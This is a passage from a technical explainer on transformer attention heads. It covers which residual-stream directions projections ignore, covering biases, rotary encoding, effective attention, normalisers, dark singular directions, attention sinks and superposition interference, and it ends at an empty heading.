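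A query direction has no effect on the attention weights if W_Q maps it to a vector orthogonal to the differences between the visible tokens' keys. The vector need not be orthogonal to the keys themselves, because softmax is unchanged when every score shifts by the same amount. With n visible tokens, these differences span at most n − 1 dimensions. The first token in a text can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the query contains.

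### Biases in queries, keys and values

In models that add constant biases b_Q and b_K to the queries and keys, the score expands into four terms:

x_tᵀ B x_s + b_Q · W_K x_s + b_K · W_Q x_t + b_Q · b_K

The two terms containing b_K are the same for every token s, so they cancel. The key bias can therefore change every score without affecting attention. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) tested this on classifiers based on the language model RoBERTa-large by replacing one type of bias throughout the model with random numbers between −5 and 5. The table shows the accuracy on three tasks.

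| Biases replaced | Sentiment | Inference | Duplicate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 90.6% | 92.1% |
| Key | 96.4% | 90.6% | 92.1% |
| Query | 70.1% | 41.0% | 64.3% |
| Value | 49.1% | 31.8% | 36.8% |

The query bias matters because b_Q · W_K x_s differs between tokens, giving each one an advantage or disadvantage that does not depend on the current token. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) adds a learned term of this kind to the scores and points out that, before normalisation, it multiplies a token's weight by the same positive factor for every query. A head can therefore favour certain tokens even when it reads nothing relevant from the current one.

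The value bias adds the same vector to the output wherever the head attends, because the attention weights sum to one. As Morrow notes, it could be merged into the bias of the output matrix. Replacing it does great damage, but it carries no information from any token.

Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, use the cancellation in softmax to estimate how many directions matter on real data. They apply the singular value decomposition to B, which gives pairs of directions, one on the query side and one on the key side. Each pair gets the score

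σ_i √(variance on the query side × variance on the key side)

where σ_i is its singular value and the variances measure how much real tokens differ along the two directions. In the last four layers of RoBERTa-base, they removed the lowest-scoring pairs, up to 30 percent of the total score. This left an average of 29 pairs out of 64 per head, and performance on a question-answering test fell only from 83.0 to 82.9. The same procedure in the four layers before those cut performance to 52.2. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can do without a direction.

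Ranking pairs by singular value alone did worse than ranking them using the data. On another question-answering dataset, in the same middle layers, the singular-value ranking kept about ten more pairs per head but scored 20.7, compared with 59.8 for the data-based ranking.

The formula gives a score of zero if the variance of either the queries or the keys is zero, but only constant keys produce a term that softmax removes. If the keys vary while the queries are constant, the term behaves like the query bias and can favour some tokens over others. The score can therefore classify a direction as unused even though it affects the head's attention.

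### Rotary encoding makes shared terms depend on distance

Rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. It splits the head's dimensions into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. Writing R for the rotation, the score becomes

q_tᵀ R_{s−t} k_s

and depends on the distance between the two tokens. The rotation cannot restore directions that the projections remove, but it does limit the cancellation in softmax. If every key contains the same vector c, this vector adds q_tᵀ R_{s−t} c to the score of token s, which now varies with distance.

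If the query and the shared vector are both (1, 0) in one pair of dimensions, then without rotation the shared vector adds 1 to every score. With a rotation of one radian per position, it adds 1, 0.54, −0.42 and −0.99 at distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With a slow rotation of 0.0001 radians per position, it still adds 0.995 at a distance of 1,000, so the cancellation nearly holds. This fits the finding in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) that Gemma 7B uses fast rotations to attend by position and slow ones to attend by meaning.

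The key bias is a vector shared by all keys, so the proof that it has no effect fails for models with rotary encoding. The models that Namazifar and colleagues tested encode position in other ways. With rotary encoding, a feature that all tokens share can likewise change how attention varies with distance, but it still cannot distinguish tokens by their content.

Some heads depend on this effect almost entirely. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studies heads that attend mainly to tokens at fixed distances. Before the rotation, the queries of such a head are almost all multiples of one vector, and so are its keys. The scores therefore depend little on content, and the rotation produces the pattern. The weight matrices have much higher rank than the queries and keys, so their null spaces alone don't show how little of the input these heads use.

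Rotation also reduces the number of query directions that have no effect when the keys span only a few dimensions. A query component orthogonal to all the keys at one distance may not be orthogonal to them at another, so only directions that have no effect at any distance are safe to count.

### Finding the directions that match queries with keys

Null spaces show which directions a head cannot read, but not which of the others it uses to match a query with a key. The method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds these for a feature chosen in advance. For each query q, a researcher collects one key k⁺ that matches it in the feature and one key k⁻ that does not, keeping everything else alike. The contrastive covariance is the difference between two averages:

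ΔC = E[q k⁺ᵀ] − E[q k⁻ᵀ]

Each average is a d_head × d_head matrix showing how the query's coordinates vary with the key's. Contributions unrelated to the feature appear in both averages, so they cancel in the difference, ΔC. The singular value decomposition of ΔC gives pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. The number of pairs needed to account for 99 percent of the sum of the squared singular values estimates how many dimensions the feature occupies.

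The study first tested the method on single attention heads trained on an artificial task. Each of 16 items had two hidden variables and a label. The query contained one item's hidden variables, and the head had to return that item's label. As in the example with the boxes, the key projection needs the variables but not the label, and the method's derivation assumes that the key projection maps the label to approximately zero.

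The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for both variables as long as their combined dimensions fit within the head dimension. When they didn't, the trained head stored the variables in overlapping directions and the estimates became unreliable. To test the directions causally, the researchers swapped the parts of two items' keys that lay along them. Swapping the parts for both variables moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping random parts of the same size usually moved much less.

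Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Five categories each gave a rank-one matrix, and together these matrices gave a five-dimensional subspace. Swapping key components in that subspace moved much, but not all, of the attention to an item of another category, so these heads also use something else.

However, the rank of one may partly result from the experiment's design. If all queries about fruits are nearly the same vector, ΔC is roughly the outer product of that vector and the difference between two average keys, and an outer product of two vectors always has rank one.

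Another experiment used prompts with nine pairs of objects and boxes. Heads that find the right box rely on the order of the pairs, which took two or three dimensions, and on the identity of the object, which took nine or ten. Exchanging both components moved most of the attention, while exchanging random ones had a negligible effect. The researchers also split each query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. The scores split in the same way, so the remainder's contribution is the part of a score that the two features don't explain.

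A large ΔC does not prove that the feature affects attention, so interventions are essential. The average difference in score between matching and non-matching keys is the trace of ΔC, the sum of its diagonal entries. This can be zero even when the matrix is large, for example if the feature lies along one direction in the queries and a perpendicular one in the keys. Both projections then read the feature, but their dot product does not depend on whether the query and key match.

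### The null space over positions

Attention weights have their own null space, made up of changes to the weights across positions rather than directions in the residual stream. Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2, so their difference, (0.2, −0.4, 0.2), has no effect on the output.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, show that this must happen in long texts. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. A change e to the weights of n tokens leaves the output the same if

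e₁v₁ + … + e_n v_n = 0

To leave a head's output unchanged, a change to its attention weights must satisfy one equation for each dimension of the value vectors. The changes to the individual weights must also sum to zero so that the weights still sum to one. With n tokens and a head dimension of d_head, this leaves at least n − d_head − 1 independent changes whenever n exceeds d_head + 1. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive. With 128 tokens and a head dimension of 64, there are at least 63 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output.

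Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that lies in this null space, and they call what remains effective attention. In BERT, an early language model, they found that raw and effective attention differ more as texts grow longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaks on the token that separates sentences, but this peak disappears in effective attention. This can happen when the token's value vector is close to zero, as with attention sinks.

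Sun and Marasović (2021) repeated the comparison on five language tasks in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*. Effective attention gave less weight to the separator on four of them. It also gave less weight to punctuation, but not to the special token at the start of each input. Brunner and colleagues had suggested, from a single example, that effective attention ignores both the separator and the start token.

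Effective attention is the shortest vector of weights that gives the same output. This favours tokens with large values, so the weights don't measure how much each token contributes. In the example with three tokens, the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, so the third token gets more weight than the second, although the head attended to it far less.

The effective weights also may not sum to one, and some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes a version that does sum to one and offers a proof that it is never negative. However, for tokens with values 0, 1, 2 and 3 and weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the paper's projection gives 0.68, 0.39, 0.11 and −0.18, which contradicts the proof.

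A more serious objection to Brunner and colleagues is that a head can only produce weights that its queries and keys can generate, as Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. The matrix of all scores in a text has rank at most d_head. Taking logarithms of a set of weights recovers the scores behind them, up to one constant per row. For a typical alternative set of weights, these scores have a much higher rank, so the head cannot produce it.

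Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with a classifier of film reviews whose head dimension was 64. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative sets of attention weights using Brunner and colleagues' method. Every set required scores of higher rank than the head could produce. This shows that the original proof is incomplete, but not that the weights are unique. Randomly constructed alternatives almost always have high rank, so the test could easily miss special ones that a head can generate. They conclude only that attention is more identifiable than previously thought.

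If the keys and values stay fixed and only one query changes, the query has d_head free numbers, and keeping the output the same imposes d_head equations. Because there are as many equations as unknowns, there is generally no continuous range of other queries that give the same output.

The reply limits which other attention patterns a head could have produced, but individual weights are still not a reliable guide to the output, because part of the pattern the head did produce can lie in the null space over positions, where it contributes nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues' main remedy is to enlarge the value vectors to the full width of the model, so that the null space appears only in longer texts. In their one-layer classifiers with 512-dimensional values, the null space stayed empty up to about 380 tokens, and accuracy was generally similar or better.

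## Does lying in the null space mean a feature is ignored?

If a direction lies in the null space of a query, key or value projection, adding any amount of it to the projection's normalised input does not change the projection's output. This holds only for that projection, and only for changes that lie entirely in its null space. It also applies to the vector after normalisation, whereas researchers usually look for features in the residual stream before normalisation. Concluding that the head ignores a feature therefore takes several further steps, any of which can fail.

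### Effects through the normaliser

RMSNorm divides a residual vector h by its length:

RMSNorm(h) = √d h / ‖h‖

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes RMSNorm as dividing the hidden state h by its length ‖h‖, with the learned gains merged into the next matrix. We can split h into a part r in the projection's read subspace and a part n in its null space. The projection's output depends on r/‖h‖. Since ‖h‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖n‖², the length of n affects the output, but its direction does not.

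If r has length 3 and n has length 4, then h has length 5 and the read share is 3/5 = 0.6. If n grows to 40, the length of h becomes √(9 + 1,600) ≈ 40.1 and the read share falls to 0.075. The output shrinks eightfold even though r, the part that the projection reads, is unchanged.

In a model without biases, dividing a query by eight divides all its attention scores by eight. Scores of 4 and 0 give weights of 98 and 2 percent, but after the division they become 0.5 and 0, which give 62 and 38 percent. The head still favours the same token, but much less strongly. If a token's key shrinks, only that token's score moves toward zero, so the token loses attention if its score was positive and gains attention if it was negative. If its value shrinks, the token contributes less to the output.

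This effect is small for most features and matters mainly when the null part of the vector is large compared with the rest. Adding a perpendicular feature of length 1 to a vector of length 5 gives a length of √26 ≈ 5.1, which reduces the output by 2 percent. If a feature switches sign, from +1 to −1, and is perpendicular to everything else in the vector, the length stays the same and the guarantee holds exactly. The normaliser also passes on only a single number, and that number does not identify which null feature changed.

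Trained models do use this route. The clearest example involves the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final residual vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small that have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. These neurons write almost entirely to about a dozen directions whose gains in the unembedding are close to zero. The researchers fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss, both with the normaliser working as usual and with its divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect for six of the unusual neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The unusual neurons lengthen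 the residual vector, which makes the model less confident, usually without changing its top prediction.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by retraining GPT-2 models with a constant in place of the divisor. Fixing any of the three strongest such neurons at its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the retrained version.

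Attention heads also affect the logits through the divisor. Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect on the logits while holding the divisor fixed. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, such estimates were wrong by 49 percent of the average true effect.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at the inputs to a model's layers. In one model with 24.6 billion parameters, coordinate 304 of the residual stream was large at nearly every token, but its learned gain after the normaliser was as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most coordinates. The layers therefore barely read the coordinate, but its size makes the normaliser shrink all the others.

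To test whether such large values are useful, Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters and capped the residual stream's values. In a version designed to need few attention sinks, a cap of 10 raised the final loss by only 0.003, and the cap also removes any other function of the large values. In a more informative experiment, they added a learned gate that could rescale the normalised vector directly. The largest value fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly, which suggests that the model had used the large values for rescaling.

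### Small gains and large values

For an approximate null space there is no guarantee, even with the normaliser's divisor held fixed. A feature with unit direction f and value a contributes a vector of length

|a| ‖W f‖

to the projection's output. A gain of 0.1 and a value of 300 give 30, while a gain of 5 and a value of 2 give 10. The direction with the small gain contributes three times as much, although a threshold of a tenth of the largest gain would place it in the approximate null space. The normaliser divides both contributions by the same number, so their ratio stays the same.

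How much a feature helps tell inputs apart depends on how much its value varies. A feature that equals 300 at every token contributes the same vector everywhere, while one that alternates between 0 and 300 can make a large difference.

In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) measured this trade-off at the unembedding. Xu took the 5 percent of input directions with the smallest singular values, replaced the final residual vector's component along them with its average over other texts, and did the same for random sets of equally many directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the component along the smallest singular directions moved the logits only about a quarter as much per unit of squared length as replacing it along the random sets. But it changed the residual vector by 4.5 times as much squared length, so the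 total squared movement of the logits was 1.19 times that of the random sets.

Large values do not always make up for small gains. In two Qwen models, Xu found two or three directions in this group with gains less than a twentieth of the group's median. They accounted for about 40 percent of the squared length of the change. When Xu left them out and compared changes of equal length, the group's effect on the predictions rose from about 4 times that of random changes to about 8 times. These directions varied a lot but had little effect. A single threshold can put directions like these in the same approximate null space as directions that do affect the predictions.

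### Copies and correlates

A feature may also appear along more than one direction. Take the toy projection with rows (3, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), whose null space contains the past-tense direction f = (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0). Suppose the model also stores past tense at half strength in the second coordinate. Changing a verb from present to past then changes the residual vector by

(0.8, 0.5, −0.6, 0)

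and the output by (0, 1). The null occupancy of f is still 1, but the head can read the tense from the second coordinate.

Whether a researcher notices this depends on how they chose the direction. The difference between the average past-tense and present-tense vectors contains both copies. Its squared length is 1.25, of which 1 lies in the null space, so its null occupancy is 0.8 and the response is visible. A classifier trained to detect tense might use only one copy, since either is enough to classify every example.

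A correlate is a different feature that tends to occur with the first. For instance, "yesterday" is more common in past-tense sentences. A head that reads "yesterday" but not tense will behave differently, on average, in past-tense and present-tense sentences. It still ignores tense, because changing only the tense would not affect it. Averages over ordinary text cannot separate a copy from a correlate, but we can separate them using pairs of sentences that differ only in tense, because the copy changes with the verb while "yesterday" stays the same.

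Attention heads can also copy features to other tokens. *Attention Sinks* (2025) analyses a two-layer attention model trained to average a sequence of numbers. Tokens that attend to the same sink receive a copy of an unusually large feature from it, and this copy marks them as a group for later processing. So a later head may respond to the feature at the marked tokens even if it takes nothing from the sink itself. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, by contrast, sinks add almost nothing to the tokens that attend to them.

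### Directions that one component barely reads and another needs

Even when one component ignores a direction, another may depend on it. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) investigated this in LLaMa2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The singular values of the unembedding show how strongly each direction of the residual stream affects the logits. Cancedda called the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values "dark", by analogy with dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly. The 13-billion-parameter model, with a width of 5,120, has 256 dark directions.

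Cancedda first hypothesized that a model might use dark directions to store information for later in the text without interfering with next-token prediction. Another possibility was that these directions held only useless output. Some attention heads and some MLPs, the layers that process each token separately, had weights that let them write mainly to dark directions, but examining the weights could not establish whether anything important happened there.

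#### The filters

To find out, Cancedda sorted the unembedding's input directions by singular value and divided them into 20 equal bands. If the columns of V_k are the directions in the first k bands, then the filter

Φ_k = V_k V_kᵀ

keeps a vector's components in those bands and removes the rest. Φ₁₉ therefore removes only the dark band. Another set of filters removed only signals that were dark for both the unembedding and the embedding, the matrix that converts input tokens into vectors. Cancedda applied the filters either to the output of one MLP or to the whole residual stream after one layer, and measured the loss on 405 English prompts with 13,268 tokens. Filters that removed random directions served as a comparison.

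Removing the dark directions made the model worse, so they are not useless. When Cancedda filtered the output of the MLP in layer 3 of the 13-billion-parameter model, the loss remained poor until the filter let through the last 5 percent of directions. In the residual stream, removing signals dark for both matrices did more harm than removing random directions, up to somewhere between layers 20 and 25.

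#### The link to attention sinks

The explanation lies in the first token, which serves as the attention sink. The MLP in layer 3 adds a very long vector, almost entirely in the dark directions, to this token's residual stream. The vector stays there through most of the model and attracts the surplus attention, until the last few layers erase it. The smallest model creates such a vector in layer 1, and the largest builds it up in layers 2 and 8.

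A swap test supported this explanation. Instead of deleting the components that a filter would remove, Cancedda swapped them with the components at the same position and layer in a different text. This disrupted the information at every token except the first, whose residual vector is the same in every text because it cannot depend on later tokens. With the swap, restoring the last 5 percent of directions no longer sharply improved the loss. The sharp improvement returned when Cancedda filtered only the first token. The dark band therefore mattered mainly because of the information it held at the first token.

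Cancedda then designed filters that kept the dark band but removed bands just above it. Applied after layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, such a filter could remove 25 percent of all directions and raise the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. With the dark band intact, the model still wrote coherently after losing 10 to 20 percent of the directions. Removing the signals that were dark for both matrices often made it repeat itself. Cancedda suggests that this happens because heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens.

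Some other tokens also received a lot of attention, and from about layer 13 onward they had unusually large dark components. But their residual vectors were almost perpendicular to the first token's, so it remained unclear whether they were additional sinks. The experiments used only LLaMa2 models before instruction tuning, with a small sample of English text and a separate test on code.

#### What later studies add

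"Dark" directions are not null, because the unembedding still reads them weakly. The unembedding has far more rows than columns, so its shape, unlike that of a head's projections, does not force it to discard any directions. In the ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models that Xu tested, the average squared gain over the bottom 5 percent of directions was 31 to 41 percent of the average over all directions, which corresponds to an erasure score of about 0.71 to 0.76.

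Xu also found that they affect predictions directly, without involving attention sinks. Cancedda had already found some evidence of this, since removing the dark band after the final layers raised the loss more than removing random directions did. Xu tested it by changing the final residual vector, after which there is no more attention. Changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but they altered the most likely token in 25 to 48 percent of texts, compared with 10 to 29 percent for the random changes.

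This happens because the logits cover the whole vocabulary, while the prediction depends mostly on a few plausible tokens. After "The capital of Australia is", a small change in the difference between the logits of "Canberra" and "Sydney" can affect the prediction more than large changes to the logits of thousands of implausible tokens. Xu found that the bottom band contained several times its proportional share of the difference between the two leading candidates. However, in the median text the band affected the loss about as much as random directions did, and most of the average increase came from a tenth of the texts.

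Attention weights also come from a softmax, so a small change in the scores of two leading tokens could change which one a head attends to most. Xu did not test this but cites evidence that the smallest singular values of matrices inside the model can matter too.

More recent work also qualifies the link between dark signals and attention sinks. Sun and colleagues found that rearranging the normalisers could suppress the massive activations that sink tokens usually have, while preserving the sinks. Similarly, Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 models without a normaliser, the first token's residual vector was no longer exceptionally long, but the share of heads that gave that token at least 30 percent of their attention fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 percent. Cancedda's experiments show how the LLaMa2 models produce sinks, but other models can apparently produce them without such a long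 vector.

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) looked beyond sinks in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda split the residual stream into two parts. The first contained the direction of the predicted token and the directions that varied most between prompts, and the second contained the rest. On questions with one-word answers, the first part had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, out of thousands. The directions in the second part were only weakly aligned with the prediction, but disrupting them damaged text generation at every step. This shows that a direction's weak effect on the next token is poor evidence that the rest of the model can do without it. However, the second part makes up nearly the whole residual stream, so the result does not show that any particular direction in it is necessary.

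### Directions that a head can read but that never vary

A head does not necessarily use every direction in its read subspace. If a direction has a gain of 5 but the same value at every token, it cannot help the head tell tokens apart. For queries and keys, Sanyal and colleagues look for such cases by scoring each pair of directions on both gain and variation.

As in RoBERTa, removing low-scoring pairs from Llama-2-7B did little harm in some layers but more in others. Sanyal and colleagues identified some layers as redundant, and the table compares these with an equal number of other layers. In each case they removed the lowest-scoring pairs, which together made up to 10 percent of the total score for Llama-2-7B and up to 30 percent for RoBERTa-base.

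| Model and test | Original model | Pairs removed from redundant layers | Pairs removed from other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, perplexity (lower is better) | 5.47 | 5.58 | 8.11 |
| Llama-2-7B, general knowledge questions | 45.3% | 44.7% | 40.9% |
| RoBERTa-base, questions about news articles | 57.95 | 56.25 | 25.87 |

In the RoBERTa test, the researchers measured variation on one question-answering dataset and tested the model on another. The distinction between redundant and important layers carried over, and in a separate test it was the same with 100 examples as with 19,548. So the choice of examples does not fully explain the unused pairs. But both datasets contain English questions about written passages, so the model might still use these directions for other languages or for code.

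It is less clear how well the score alone identifies redundant layers. In the image classifier ViT-B, Sanyal and colleagues label layers 6 to 8 as redundant, although the same threshold saved more than three times as much computation in layers 0 to 2. Accuracy after removal was slightly higher for layers 6 to 8, which suggests the labels partly reflect measured accuracy. Measuring variation also helped ViT-B much less than RoBERTa. Compared with ranking pairs by singular value alone, it improved accuracy by at most 0.74 percentage points in ViT-B and by 39 points in RoBERTa.

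The method does not cover value projections, where a direction with a constant value has a different effect. Like a value bias, it adds the same vector to the head's output wherever the head attends, and later layers may depend on that vector. Setting the value to zero could therefore damage the model even if the head never uses the direction to distinguish between inputs. Replacing the value with its average, as Xu did at the unembedding, avoids this problem.

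### What weights and data can establish

The weights determine which changes a projection can respond to, and recorded residual vectors show which changes occur. The table lists what each kind of evidence can establish about a feature whose direction is known.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | The projection's gain for the feature, and whether its output stays the same when the normalised input changes only along that direction | Whether the feature varies in real text, how large it becomes, and whether it has copies or correlates |
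| Data alone | How much the feature varies in the sampled text, and which other directions vary with it | Whether any head reads the feature, and whether it varies more in other text |
| Weights and data together | How much the feature's variation in the sampled text changes the head's queries, keys and values, including through the normaliser | Whether the model's behaviour depends on those changes, which requires an intervention such as activation patching |

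## How does superposition complicate the reading?

A residual vector usually contains many features, and in superposition their directions overlap. A head that reads one feature therefore also responds slightly to many others, and almost no feature lies exactly in a null space. Whether the head ignores a feature then depends on how large the head's response to it is compared with the combined response to everything else.

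### How much interference reaches a head

A model that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot put them all at right angles to one another, though training could still place some of them exactly in a projection's null space. If GPT-2 small instead stored 20,000 features in random directions, even the feature that a given projection ignored most would typically have about 4 percent of its squared length in the subspace that projection reads.

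Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036 (1/√768), positive or negative. If a head measures how much of one feature a token has, each unit of an unrelated feature changes the measurement by about 0.036. One such change hardly matters, but many can add up.

Suppose a token has 50 active features, each of length 1 and in a random direction. It also has a wanted feature of length 1 that lies entirely in the head's 64-dimensional read subspace. The table shows the expected squared lengths.

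| Where we measure | Wanted feature | The other 50 features together |
|---|---|---|
| In the whole read subspace | 1 | 50 × 64/768 ≈ 4.2 |
| Along the wanted feature's own direction | 1 | 50/768 ≈ 0.065 |

The head's read subspace contains four times as much interference as signal. But the interference is spread over 64 dimensions, and only a 64th of it falls along the wanted feature.

Attention scores benefit from this because a query selects a single direction in key space. If that direction matches the wanted feature, the feature adds 1 to the score, and the other active features add noise with a standard deviation of √0.065 ≈ 0.26. The feature stands out at a single token, but the head compares many tokens. Among 1,000 tokens without the feature, the largest noise would typically be about 0.8. With 200 active features per token instead of 50, it would be about 1.7, and some tokens without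 the feature would outscore one that has it.

Value vectors have no such protection from interference. All 64 numbers in a value vector go into the head's output, along with the interference, so later layers have to separate out the information they use.

In the example with 50 features, an unwanted feature of length 1 changes the score by about 0.04, while the background noise is 0.26. The head effectively ignores the feature, even though its null occupancy is only average. With a length of 20, the same feature would change the score by about 0.7 and could redirect the head's attention.

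### Connections that serve no purpose

With B = W_Qᵀ W_K, the weights of a head determine a connection between every pair of features:

w_ij = f_iᵀ B f_j

The connection between features i and j is how much the attention score rises when the current token has one unit of feature i and the other token has one unit of feature j. Because features overlap, nearly all these connections are nonzero, including those between features unrelated to the head's function. A connection that exists only as a side effect of superposition is called an interference weight.

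Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied how well interference weights can be told apart from real connections. Their simplest model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to recover them. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, so the real connections are known in advance. When they trained two copies from different random starting points, the real connections were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

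Interference can be defined in two ways. One compares the observed weights with the ideal weights that a model without superposition would have. The other counts a connection as real if removing it alone increases the loss. Both require too much computation for large models, because 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections.

Treating small connections as interference works in the simplest toy model but not in a harder one, where 128 features in 16 dimensions have to carry out a more complex calculation and real and interference weights overlap in size. The same overlap had appeared earlier in a real one-layer language model. Olah and colleagues therefore tested several easily computed measures, including a connection's size, its average effect and how often it is active. They found the results more promising when they counted how much of the total benefit a measure recovered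 rather than how many real connections it found. They describe all of this work as preliminary.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including the query-key connections of its four heads. They estimated each connection's effectiveness, or how much it changes the model's predictions. For a sample, they also measured helpfulness, the average rise in loss when they removed the connection.

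The token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", is a clear example of interference. Its strongest direct connection to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. But it is about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective connections, because other parts of the model outweigh it.

Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so the size of a weight is not good evidence of a connection's function. Effectiveness was a better guide. Removing the least effective 70 percent of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective connections were nearly all helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

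The model was still complex without the interference. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6 percent were helpful on average, though 2.4 percent of the sample provided 90 percent of the benefit. Turner and colleagues suspect that the model would look simpler if they described it with better-chosen features.

They also found large connections that cancel each other out. One feature, active at line breaks, has its largest positive input weights from token positions. Position also reaches this feature through the attention heads, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the total is nearly constant. Position therefore has little effect on the feature, even though both routes carry it strongly and neither has it in a null space.

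### How training can separate features

The calculation with 50 features assumed random directions, but training can arrange features so that they interfere less. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studies this in a toy model with one attention head. Each token is a sum of features with random strengths, and the model learns the features' directions together with the head's query and key matrices. One part of the loss penalises overlap between features by measuring how well the model can recover their strengths from a token. The other measures whether the head attends to tokens with a chosen feature when the current token has that feature's chosen partner.

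With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no attention head, the features formed ten opposite-facing pairs, each on its own axis. Adding a head that had to match one feature with another moved those two features to right angles with all the rest. The other 18 features shared the remaining eight dimensions. The head's matrix B developed one large singular value. Its two singular vectors, one for the current token and one for the attended token, aligned with the two matched features, so the head could ignore the other 18 almost completely.

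The same happened with 20 feature pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions. The most important pair received the largest singular value, the next pair the second largest, and so on. In a smaller model with four pairs, these alignments formed one after another during training.

This solution uses many dimensions, since every feature that the head matches gets its own. If each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads used ten features that no other head used, those features would need 1,440 dimensions, almost twice the width of the residual stream. Heads in a real model must therefore share features or tolerate interference.

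#### What the theorem establishes

Franco and colleagues also derive which directions a head should read when features overlap. Let the columns of X be all the features that can occur in the current token, and the columns of Y those that can occur in the attended token. If the head has to match feature x₁ with feature y₁, the theorem gives a matrix of rank one with singular vectors proportional to

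(X Xᵀ)⁻¹ x₁ and (Y Yᵀ)⁻¹ y₁

If the features are spread evenly in all directions, X Xᵀ and Y Yᵀ are multiples of the identity matrix and the singular vectors are exactly x₁ and y₁. Otherwise, the inverse matrices turn the singular vectors away from features that would interfere.

Suppose a two-dimensional space has only two features, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The formula gives the direction (1, −0.75). Its dot product with x₁ is 1 and with x₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the head ignores x₂ exactly. But the direction no longer matches x₁, so 36 percent of the squared length of x₁ lies in the head's null space. A feature that the head reads can thus have substantial null occupancy, because the head's direction is tilted to ignore another feature.

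This exact solution fails when there are more features than dimensions. If we add a third feature, x₃ = (0, 1), the formula gives (0.82, −0.24). The responses to the three features are 0.82, 0.30 and −0.24, so none of the features is null any more.

The proof relies on a stronger assumption than the informal result suggests, namely that the head is trained to imitate a target head that already uses these corrected directions. Under that assumption, the trained head must end up with the same matrix as the target. The proof does not show that a head trained on the rule "attend when both features are present" would always find those directions. Another theorem explains why features move apart, but only for a simplified case with two pairs of features and a fixed attention matrix.

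#### Uneven features and crowded heads

Real features are spread unevenly. To estimate how unevenly, Franco and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For GPT-2 small, the list had 24,576 directions per layer. On a scale where 0 means perfectly even, the layers scored between 10 and 55. The paper's mathematical guarantee of approximate alignment requires a score below 0.5, so it does not cover GPT-2 small.

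The evidence for this range comes only from the toy model. The researchers fixed the features' directions, made them progressively more uneven and trained only the head. Even at scores near GPT-2's maximum, the features had an average cosine above 0.75 with their best-matching singular vectors. A random direction in ten dimensions has an average cosine of about 0.6 with the best match among ten perpendicular directions, so this result is weaker support than it may seem. Correcting the singular vectors for the features' overlap, as the theorem suggests, improved the alignment significantly.

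In other experiments, a head had more pairs of features to match than dimensions. When a head had five dimensions and up to ten pairs, most of its singular directions each represented one important pair. The least important pairs all shared the direction with the smallest singular value, so the head could not distinguish them and could match a feature with the wrong partner. A threshold that treated this direction as approximately null would therefore miss several features.

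### When the smallest singular values contribute most

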